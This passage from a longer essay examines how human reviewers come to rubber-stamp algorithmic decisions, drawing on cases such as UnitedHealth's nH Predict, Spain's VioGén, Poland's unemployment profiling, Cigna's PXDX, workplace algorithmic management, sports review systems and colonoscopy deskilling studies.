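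The reported target and Optum's statement could both be accurate. A doctor might apply Medicare's criteria to every denial while the staff who manage the patient's stay have a strong reason to end it near the projected date. The doctor would formally decide coverage, but the projection would already have affected which cases reached her and when.

No court has decided whether this happened. The families of two deceased members sued in 2023, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare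 Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, a narrower question than whether an algorithm should have any part in such decisions.

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting the families' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories. By August the sides were arguing over a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families complained that UnitedHealth had waited too long to invoke it. The documents could matter more than the verdict for the argument that the algorithm came to make the decisions, because the strength of a target depends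 on the consequences of missing it, and STAT's report of the 1 percent goal does not by itself establish what happened to employees who missed it.

### VioGén, a score that police can only raise

Spanish police have used an algorithm called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer another attack. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the aggressor used a weapon or has shown signs of jealousy, and the software adds up the weighted answers. Until 2025 it rated the risk at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at a low level mainly gets follow-up calls, while one at the extreme level may get 24-hour protection.

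Police accept the score about 95 percent of the time, officials told the New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be much older. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, gives the same number and traces it to a 2014 publication. The audit describes it in one place as 95 percent of cases and in another as 95 percent of officers, which would be quite different.

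Even if the number is current, it does not mean that officers agree with 95 percent of the scores. They can raise a score, but the rules forbid them to lower one, rather than just penalizing them for it. If officers thought 5 percent of scores were too low and another 5 percent too high, and raised all the low ones, they would accept 95 percent of the scores while agreeing with only 90 percent.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the security branch of Spain's interior ministry, keeps this restriction for VioGén 2, the version that took effect in June 2025. It also lets officers raise a score only to protect the victim better, and only on the basis of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. An officer who thinks the form gives too little weight to a knife has a doubtful case for overriding it, because the form already covers weapons.

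Raising the level also creates work, because each level carries compulsory protective measures. If these exceed what an officer's unit can do, the officer must tell whoever can assign more staff and record the problem in the system. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising the level there adds to a workload the unit already cannot manage. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, but found no data on how this affected the women.

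The score can also put pressure on people who had no part in producing it. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. A few days later she won a restraining order, but family and friends told the Times that her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

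In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her VioGén rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Judges are supposed to check the police assessment independently, but a judge who relies on the score may repeat its error.

These cases do not show that officers would have done better without VioGén. The Times found that 55 of 98 women (56 percent) whose scores appeared in judicial reviews of later killings had been scored at negligible or low risk. According to figures given by Eticas, these two levels covered 94 percent of active cases in 2015 and 87 percent in 2021. If the scores had been unrelated to the risk of being killed, around nine in ten of the women killed would be expected to come from those levels. Women with higher scores were heavily over-represented among the dead, even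 though they received more protection.

The interior ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent since 2007. Other changes in policing and law could explain part of that fall, and the authorities could hardly test this by leaving a comparison group of women without assessments.

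VioGén 2 no longer has a "no risk" level, a change that officials described as part of a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). This removes a label that could falsely reassure a victim, but it does little to help an officer who believes a low score is wrong and has no staff to spare.

### Poland's unemployed and their profiles

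In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information. Some of these, such as age, sex and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview in which clerks picked answers from a list. The profile determined what help someone could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

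The ministry presented the system as advice and let clerks refuse the computer's choice. But it also wanted more uniform decisions across nearly 350 towns and cities, which gave clerks a reason not to refuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that clerks overrode just under one profile in 100. They rarely did so mainly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. That fear closely resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty, because both concern what happens if an override goes wrong.

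In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. A job centre could find profiling useless without thinking its results were wrong, and its answer may not reflect the views of every clerk there. Even so, it is hard to attribute the clerks' override rate of below 1 percent to trust in the system.

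The override rate also misses some of the ways clerks used their discretion. In many offices the computer's result was final, but in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes they adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who had to choose one of 22 answers to describe someone's main obstacle to finding work could influence the profile before the computer calculated it. She would then have no need to override the result, and the records would show that she agreed with it.

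*How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, argues that earlier work on oversight focused too much on people's mental limitations. It found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how caseworkers supervised the algorithm. Differences between offices support this finding, because the software was the same in all of them but its authority varied greatly.

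Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had decided by itself which personal data the tool would use, when parliament should have set this out in law. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Seconds per decision

Lack of time can make people comply with an algorithm even when nobody would punish them for overriding it. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and checking one properly takes 12 minutes. She can check 40. If 20 of the 200 are wrong and she can't tell which ones look suspicious, she will catch about four of the errors, however skilled and independent she is. Whoever set her quota has in effect decided that the other 160 recommendations will be accepted unchecked.

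In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme version at Cigna, another American health insurer. A system called PXDX checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

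At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 in ten seconds, which is a fifth of a second each. Nobody can read a claim that fast, so the doctors were supplying signatures that many state laws require from a physician. These figures don't show whether they trusted the system.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that the system is simple sorting software rather than artificial intelligence. The last point is probably true, but even simple software working from a list of codes can settle a decision if nobody looks at the file.

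Cigna may also have put pressure on doctors who did read files. Debby Day, a former medical director there, told ProPublica in 2024 that managers measured how quickly doctors handled cases and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna responded that it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. A speed target like this gives doctors a reason to agree with the algorithm or the nurse's draft they receive, even if it doesn't require them to, because agreeing is much faster than investigating.

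In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported a similar pattern in war. Its journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, and the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

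At twenty seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, although officers may not have reviewed every name at that speed. Their main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in these roles. The officers told +972 that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not men it had confused with militants.

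The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack is lawful. This directly conflicts with the officers' account of what they did, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. If the officers are right, they also felt pressure from their superiors. One recalled them shouting for more targets, which Lavender could supply faster than any analyst.

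The time per decision is harder to calculate for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each target could have had more than an hour of review, and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before.

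One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the intelligence was outdated, even a careful reviewer might have approved the target. If commanders ignored warnings, the human check worked until they overruled it. Only the third explanation would mean that people accepted a machine's output without checking it.

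Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His first statement does little to narrow down the three explanations, because all of them are compatible with a human making the final decision.

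People who use coding agents face a milder pressure, mostly from their own impatience. No supervisor punishes them for refusing an agent's request, but the agent stops working until they answer, so each careful check delays their own project. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its requests for permission, for example to run a command or change a file. The rate doesn't measure whether users read the requests. If 5 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, users with this approval rate would refuse 70, which might include all five dangerous ones or none of them.

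Anthropic's figures also suggest that people eventually stop answering individual requests. New users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. In Baum and Laux's terms, they moved from being a gate to being a switch. This could be a sensible use of limited attention if the user notices a harmful step before the agent completes it.

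### The algorithm as a manager's instrument

In most of these cases the pressure came from people. If STAT's report is accurate, managers set the 1 percent target at UnitedHealth. A ministry wanted Polish clerks to decide more uniformly, and Israeli commanders reportedly demanded more targets. One could object that the algorithm is only a tool they use to control their staff, and that talk of machines taking over hides who is responsible.

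The evidence supports much of this objection. The Polish offices show that identical software can decide the outcome in one town and play a minor role in another, which would be odd if its authority came from the software. VioGén is a less obvious example, because its designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them. A "low risk" label therefore reflects those resources as well as a prediction. A police commander in Seville told the Times that his province gets about 20 new cases a day and could not possibly protect every victim. Somebody would have to turn most of them away even without the algorithm.

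But managers who demand compliance do not decide the individual cases. Whoever built or updated the program determines what it recommends, and an employer can punish departures from those recommendations without knowing in advance what they will be. Suppose a rehabilitation company holds its staff to within 1 percent of a program's projections, and an update to the program shortens every projection by two days. Patients will go home about two days earlier, although no manager has adopted a new discharge policy and perhaps none has noticed the change.

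Algorithms that project each patient's length of stay also change what managers can ask for. Without projections, an insurer could tell its staff to keep the average stay below 17 days, and they could still give a frail patient 25 days by discharging stronger patients sooner. With a projection for each patient, the insurer can measure how far each stay deviates from it and question the employee responsible. The insurer could try to get projections from human experts instead, but they would cost far more and would not always agree.

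The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether managers understand the recommendations they enforce. Poland's ministry set its own scoring rules and could have explained why a particular person ended up in the third profile. A company that buys its software from a vendor, and evaluates staff on how closely they follow it, may be unable to explain any of its decisions. Employees there risk a poor evaluation if they disagree with the software, and the managers who could change the rules have no particular reason to look at the cases.

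## Machines that supervise people, and who holds the authority

The clerks, doctors and police officers who signed what the software proposed were deciding about other people. Under algorithmic management, the software's output is about the worker herself, including which task she does next, how fast she should do it, and sometimes whether she keeps her job. This literally reverses the roles in Sheridan's supervisory control, where a person gave the instructions and a machine carried them out.

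The term "algorithmic management" comes from a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers by Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish. In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the economist Richard Edwards had already divided an employer's control over workers into three functions: directing their work, evaluating it and disciplining them. In 2020 Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin used the same functions to classify how employers use algorithms.

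### A driver and a warehouse picker

In the 2015 study, the app directed drivers by sending each passenger's request to a nearby driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. It evaluated them by recording how many offers they accepted and having passengers rate each trip out of five stars. Drivers whose acceptance rate or average rating fell below the company's cut-off could be disciplined by losing access to the app. The companies have since changed several of these rules, but the sequence is still typical of platform work.

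A driver can turn down any particular ride, just as a judge can reject any particular risk score. But if the platform requires drivers to accept 80 percent of offers, a driver who gets 50 in a week can refuse only ten, however good her reasons for refusing an eleventh.

A warehouse picker collects the items for customers' orders. Her scanner shows the next item and where to find it, and when she scans it, the next one appears. The software records the time of each scan, so it can also calculate how many items she picks per hour and how long she goes between scans. Amazon counted long gaps as "time off task".

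In 2019 The Verge published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon described how a warehouse in Baltimore disciplined its workers. The warehouse's system could generate warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from a supervisor, and about 300 workers lost their jobs for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. If so, the supervisors were what Baum and Laux call a switch, and a supervisor who did nothing had in effect agreed to the dismissal.

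### How many people work this way

OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. It lists 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that sanctions poor performance. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

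European workers report much less algorithmic management than firms do in the OECD's survey. Software allocates the working hours of 24 percent of workers and the tasks of 21 percent, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a survey covering every member state. Only 2 percent are subject to all the main types of monitoring and algorithmic management. The two surveys are compatible because the OECD counts a firm as an adopter even if its only tool records working time and covers only some of its staff.

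Discipline is the least common function. Across the six countries, 14 percent of managers reported tools for sanctioning poor performance, and 23 percent reported tools for rewarding good work. At American firms, however, more than three-quarters of managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American workers said that automated systems helped set their schedules or tasks, and 69 percent reported some electronic monitoring.

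Platform workers are the most closely watched. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking, and half said the platform monitored their screens.

### Output, discretion and injury

The best evidence on output comes from a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment, published in 2022. Half the pickers got their lists of items from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule. Workers in the machine group considered the process fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked 16 to 18 percent more efficiently.

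Since the assignments were equivalent, the gain came from the workers' belief about who was handing them out. They may have suspected the human distributor of saving the easy lists for friends. But the experiment tested only assigning work, so it didn't measure how the pickers would have felt about a machine that also timed them and issued warnings.

Surveys of workers who face more of these functions are less favourable. In *Computerchefer*, a study for the European centre-left think tank FEPS, Danish union members reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. The practice was already common in warehouse work. IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, found that 24 percent of the workers in its 2026 survey received a performance score. For about two in three of those, the score affected their pay, bonus or continued employment. In the same survey, 22 percent said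 that on-screen instructions had devalued their craft. Participation was voluntary, so the survey probably overrepresents workers with complaints.

However, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which draws on the Joint Research Centre's representative survey, associates these systems with less autonomy and more intense work almost only in the EU's central and eastern member states. Harm caused by the software itself should also appear in Denmark and France, so a likelier explanation is that labour law, unions and management customs affect how employers use it.

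Electronic monitoring may cause injuries by pushing people to work faster. Equitable Growth (2024) points to government investigations in which electronic quotas led workers to hurry, making injuries more likely. In the 2024 survey of American workers, people under more intense monitoring were more likely to feel they had to work faster than was safe, and to report anxiety and injuries. The survey alone doesn't show that monitoring causes these problems, because employers may monitor most closely the jobs that are already fast and dangerous.

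Amazon is the most disputed case. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that an internal company study had linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon called the report misleading and said the internal study was flawed. The software is only one of the differences between Amazon's warehouses and others that could explain the higher injury figure. Without the software, an employer could still raise quotas, but it could hardly enforce them minute by minute for thousands of pickers.

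### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

In tennis, the ball either touched the line or it did not, whereas in an office it is often impossible to say who was right when a machine corrects a person. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, reconstruct where the ball had landed. The result appeared on a large screen, and if it contradicted the umpires, their call was reversed in front of the crowd.

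Hawk-Eye recorded the ball at some tennis tournaments before players could challenge the umpire's calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to compare umpires' initial calls in 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. Umpires did not become less accurate when a machine could catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, though that difference could be chance.

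Umpires' mistakes shifted towards wrongly calling balls in. They became 8.6 percentage points more likely to make this mistake when a ball landed up to 20 millimetres out, and 4.1 points less likely to wrongly call a ball out when it landed up to 20 millimetres in. If equal numbers of balls land on either side of the line, that is about two extra mistakes per 100 calls in this band, even though accuracy over the wider area held up.

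The rules of tennis may explain this. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a player who successfully challenges the call usually just wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally. The chair umpire must then judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed, which can start another argument. An umpire who considers a wrong "out" call 1.5 times as bad as a wrong "in" call does best to call "out" only when at least 60 percent sure. The same arithmetic applies to McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty for a failed override.

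The umpires appear to have cared more about what a reversal would lead to than about how often they were overruled. Under review, players got 33.8 percent of mistaken "in" calls corrected but only 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. Umpires who wanted as few reversals as possible would have had reason to shift toward "out" calls, not toward "in" calls as these umpires did.

Umpires also responded to individual reversals by shifting their close calls for the rest of the match away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had exposed, and they shifted more after a wrong "out" call. But tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without it, the main contrast shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The data also cannot separate the effect of review by a machine from the effect of any public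 review.

The result matters to employers because a machine that corrects people's decisions also changes how they make them. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the umpires' response justifies spending about 32 percent more on review than their old error rates would suggest. If an uncorrected "in" mistake does more than about four times as much harm as an "out" mistake, the response makes review worth less.

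### Baseball's machine of appeal

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the plate decides whether the pitch went through an imaginary box called the strike zone, which makes it a strike, or missed it, which makes it a ball. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players appeal these calls to the Automated Ball-Strike System, whose ruling is final. The system uses the same camera technology as tennis. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

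The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that 5,686 of the regular season's 10,557 challenges succeeded. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59 percent of theirs, and batters won 49 percent. Players made only about four challenges per game, so the machine ruled on roughly 3 percent of the pitches that umpires called.

The machine also influenced the calls umpires made themselves. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million called pitches since 2015. In 2026 umpires moved the edges of the zone they called towards the machine's zone, by more than earlier trends predicted. The change was greatest at the bottom and the outside edge, where they had traditionally been generous to pitchers. They moved the line, as the tennis umpires had, but did not become more consistent at telling a pitch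 just inside it from one just outside.

After the machine overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust at the same edge of the zone for the rest of that game, but the adjustment had disappeared by the start of the next game. Something else must therefore have caused the season-long shift, such as training, practice or the knowledge that any call could be challenged. The league had also changed the zone by which it judged umpires, so they may have been following a new rule.

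South Korea's league went further and had the machine call every ball and strike in 2024. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reports that the overall share of pitches called strikes barely changed, but the location of those strikes did. Human umpires had called strikes on 86 percent of pitches in the upper third of the zone, and the machine called strikes on all of them. Just below the zone, umpires had called strikes on a third of pitches, and that rate fell by 15 percentage points. Umpires had also called strikes more often on the outside edge when a right-handed pitcher faced a right-handed batter, and that difference largely disappeared.

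Under the Korean system, human umpires no longer decide anything about a pitch. American umpires still make nearly all the calls and keep formal authority over those that nobody challenges, but they are learning to call the strike zone as the machine does.

### The boss behind the machine

In 2017 the management scholar Henri Schildt described algorithmic management as a process embedded in technology and no longer a human practice. On this view, authority has passed to the machine that overrules an umpire or reports a picker for slowness. The supervisor in Baltimore did not choose whom to warn, and nobody on a baseball field can reject the system's ruling. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge system as having a human in the loop but giving the algorithm the final say.

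Many labour scholars object that the authority belongs to whoever owns the machine. Edwards had already described "technical control", in which machinery sets the pace of work. An assembly line can determine a worker's every movement, but the owner decides how fast it runs. In a 2019 study of food delivery, Kathleen Griesbach and colleagues found that algorithmic control reproduces many features of older ways of controlling labour.

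The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same argument using the term "reverse centaur". A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, and in automation the word means a person assisted by a machine, such as a chess player with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head and the person is the body. Doctorow's example is a delivery driver in a van full of cameras that track the driver's eyes and movements. The van needs a driver because it cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door, and it makes the driver work at a pace they would not choose.

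Doctorow blames the employer, although the image makes the machine sound like the master. The same cameras could warn a tired driver and report nothing to the company. Whether the driver becomes a centaur or a reverse centaur depends on who buys the technology and for what purpose.

The example of baseball supports the owner's side of this dispute, because the machine's rule is public. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over the plate, from just below the kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The machine uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. For a batter 183 centimetres tall, that is 49 to 98 centimetres from the ground. A dropping curveball might clip the bottom of the rulebook's zone at the front of the plate and still pass under the rectangle.

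Wang and colleagues trace how the league arrived at this rectangle over seven years of trials, as it weighed technical limits, commercial interests, consistency with umpires' past calls, and the players' wish to keep some gamesmanship. They argue that the technology is best understood as the rule itself. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, accordingly adopts the machine's zone as the definition of a strike. The machine's ruling on each challenged call is final, but the league sets the zone it applies. If the league raised the top edge to 55 percent, the tall batter's zone would grow by nearly three centimetres and the machine would enforce the change on the next pitch.

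### An instruction that nobody can explain

An employer that cannot explain or predict its own system's instructions to workers is a harder case than baseball, where anyone with a tape measure can predict the machine's rulings. In the OECD's survey, 27 percent of managers who use such tools said that being unable to follow the system's logic was a problem in their workplace, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

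In 2023 Xabi Azagirre and colleagues described how Lyft matches drivers with passengers using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results. The program continually estimates what drivers will earn later from being in a particular place, and uses these estimates in assigning rides. Suppose such a system sends a driver across the city at 11 p.m. for a short fare while another driver is waiting closer to the passenger. An engineer could look up the numbers behind the match, but they reflect a vast number of earlier trips. Nobody at the company chose this instruction, expected it or could give the driver a reason that would make sense to her.

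There are still three arguments that authority over this driver lies with the owner. The company chose what the program should maximise. It also sets the penalty for refusing a ride, and without that penalty the instruction would be only an offer. And a company can control a program it doesn't understand by testing its overall effects. Lyft switched whole markets back and forth between its old and new systems for weeks, and estimated that the new one brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. If revenue had fallen, Lyft could have kept the old system without explaining individual matches.

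The company therefore has authority over the system, but it controls only the effects it measures. Suppose the program learned that drivers who rarely refuse a ride can be given the worst ones, because they will go anyway. Revenue would rise, the tests would look good, and the most obliging drivers would have the worst evenings. No manager would have adopted this policy, and many might reject it if asked. Until someone checks, the company has formal authority over the policy, but the program decides it, much as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model decides matters the boss has not studied.

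Unlike that subordinate, the dispatch program gains nothing from the driver's late trip and cannot answer questions about it. Calling the program her boss therefore seems wrong, but saying that her boss sent her across the city would be equally misleading. The company made a rule without knowing its consequences, and it benefits from them.

If a dispatcher had sent the driver, she could argue with the dispatcher about that trip. When the program sends her, a complaint about one trip will probably fail, because the support staff who receive it know no more than she does. A demand to change the objective or the penalty could succeed, because people at the company control those.

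### Evasion, bargaining and preference

Workers have found ways to influence such systems without permission. Lee and colleagues cite Hatim Rahman's research on workers rated by an opaque algorithm. Some experimented to find out what would raise their scores, while others protected their scores by doing less on the platform. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, who had no say in the pricing formula, were switching off their apps at the same moment to make the software register a shortage and raise fares. Once fares rose, they switched their apps back on.

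Tricks like this last only until the company, which controls the program, notices and changes it. Collective bargaining can bind the company itself. Equitable Growth's 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members found that 38 percent knew of at least one clause in their contract on automated management or surveillance. The most common clauses required employers to notify workers about these tools, and the least common gave workers access to the data. More than 40 percent of members were unsure what their contract contained, so actual coverage could be quite different. The clauses were not concentrated in the industries where workers report the most exposure to these tools.

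European unions say they are struggling to negotiate over these systems (Desmarais, 2025, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*). The EU's Platform Work Directive and court rulings on automated dismissals give them some help. In IndustriALL's survey, 18 percent of workers said they had no way to object to the system's decisions or get them corrected.

Some workers still prefer the machine, as the Alibaba pickers did. A human supervisor can have favourites or hold grudges, and someone who has suffered from that may welcome a system that applies the same rule to everyone, even a strict one. Baseball players seem to want a machine's accuracy, but not on every call. In a 2024 league survey that Wang and colleagues report, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred the challenge system, 38 percent preferred human umpires alone, and 8 percent wanted the machine to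 make every call. Fans ranked the options in the same order, though 23 percent favoured full automation. The published figures don't include umpires, whose calls the machine corrects.

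## How reliance can deepen: lost skill and feedback loops

The drivers at Reagan National Airport could push up fares because they knew their trade and could watch how the pricing software responded. People who depend on a machine for years may lose that advantage. According to the fourth step of the argument, reliance makes people less able to refuse later, so control they gave up for convenience becomes hard to take back. They might forget how to do the work. The records needed to check the machine might fill up with its own decisions, or organisations might stop paying for the staff and training needed to go back.

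Experiments that test whether people defer to a machine in the moment can't show that they lose skill, because someone who accepts a wrong answer today may still be able to reject one next year. A proper test needs people who have used a machine for a while and then have to work without it.

### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over the routine adjustments, leaving the operator to watch the controller and take over if it failed. But taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator makes few adjustments when changing the level of a process, and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. After enough time spent only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced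 one.

Designers tend to automate the easy parts of a job, because those are the parts they know how to automate, and the machine is most likely to fail in unusual conditions. The operator therefore takes over when the job is hardest, with little recent practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes the observation that automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of operators to monitor an automated system hides the problem. They learned the job by hand, so a plant can rely on their skill for years before anyone notices that their successors never had it.

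People who take over a task from a machine they have been supervising do worse than people who were doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. One cause is lost skill, and the other is poor situation awareness, meaning that the operator does not know what is going on. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. An hour is too short a time to forget how to navigate, so these participants had probably lost track of events rather than lost a skill. An operator can catch up on events in minutes, but rebuilding a lost skill may take months of practice.

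Sometimes the operator never had the skill. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the system was on some days and off on others, and the same doctors worked both with and without it.

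*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after an AI system arrived. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were specialists with nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

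The clinics changed in other ways over the same months. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics filled the free appointments from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which barely changed the result, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. The detection rate fell by 12 points at the clinic where it had been highest, at 39.7 percent, perhaps partly because the earlier months had been unusually good.

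The colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, less than the 28.4 percent they had found alone before. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4 percent to about 34. Both later rates, with and without AI, are roughly what one would expect if the later patients had about a fifth fewer adenomas. They would also fit if the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the decline.

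Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, which is closer to a bad habit than to forgetting. They also point out that if doctors who alternate between working with and without AI get worse on the days without it, trials that compare the two will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

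A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period in which they used AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

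| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

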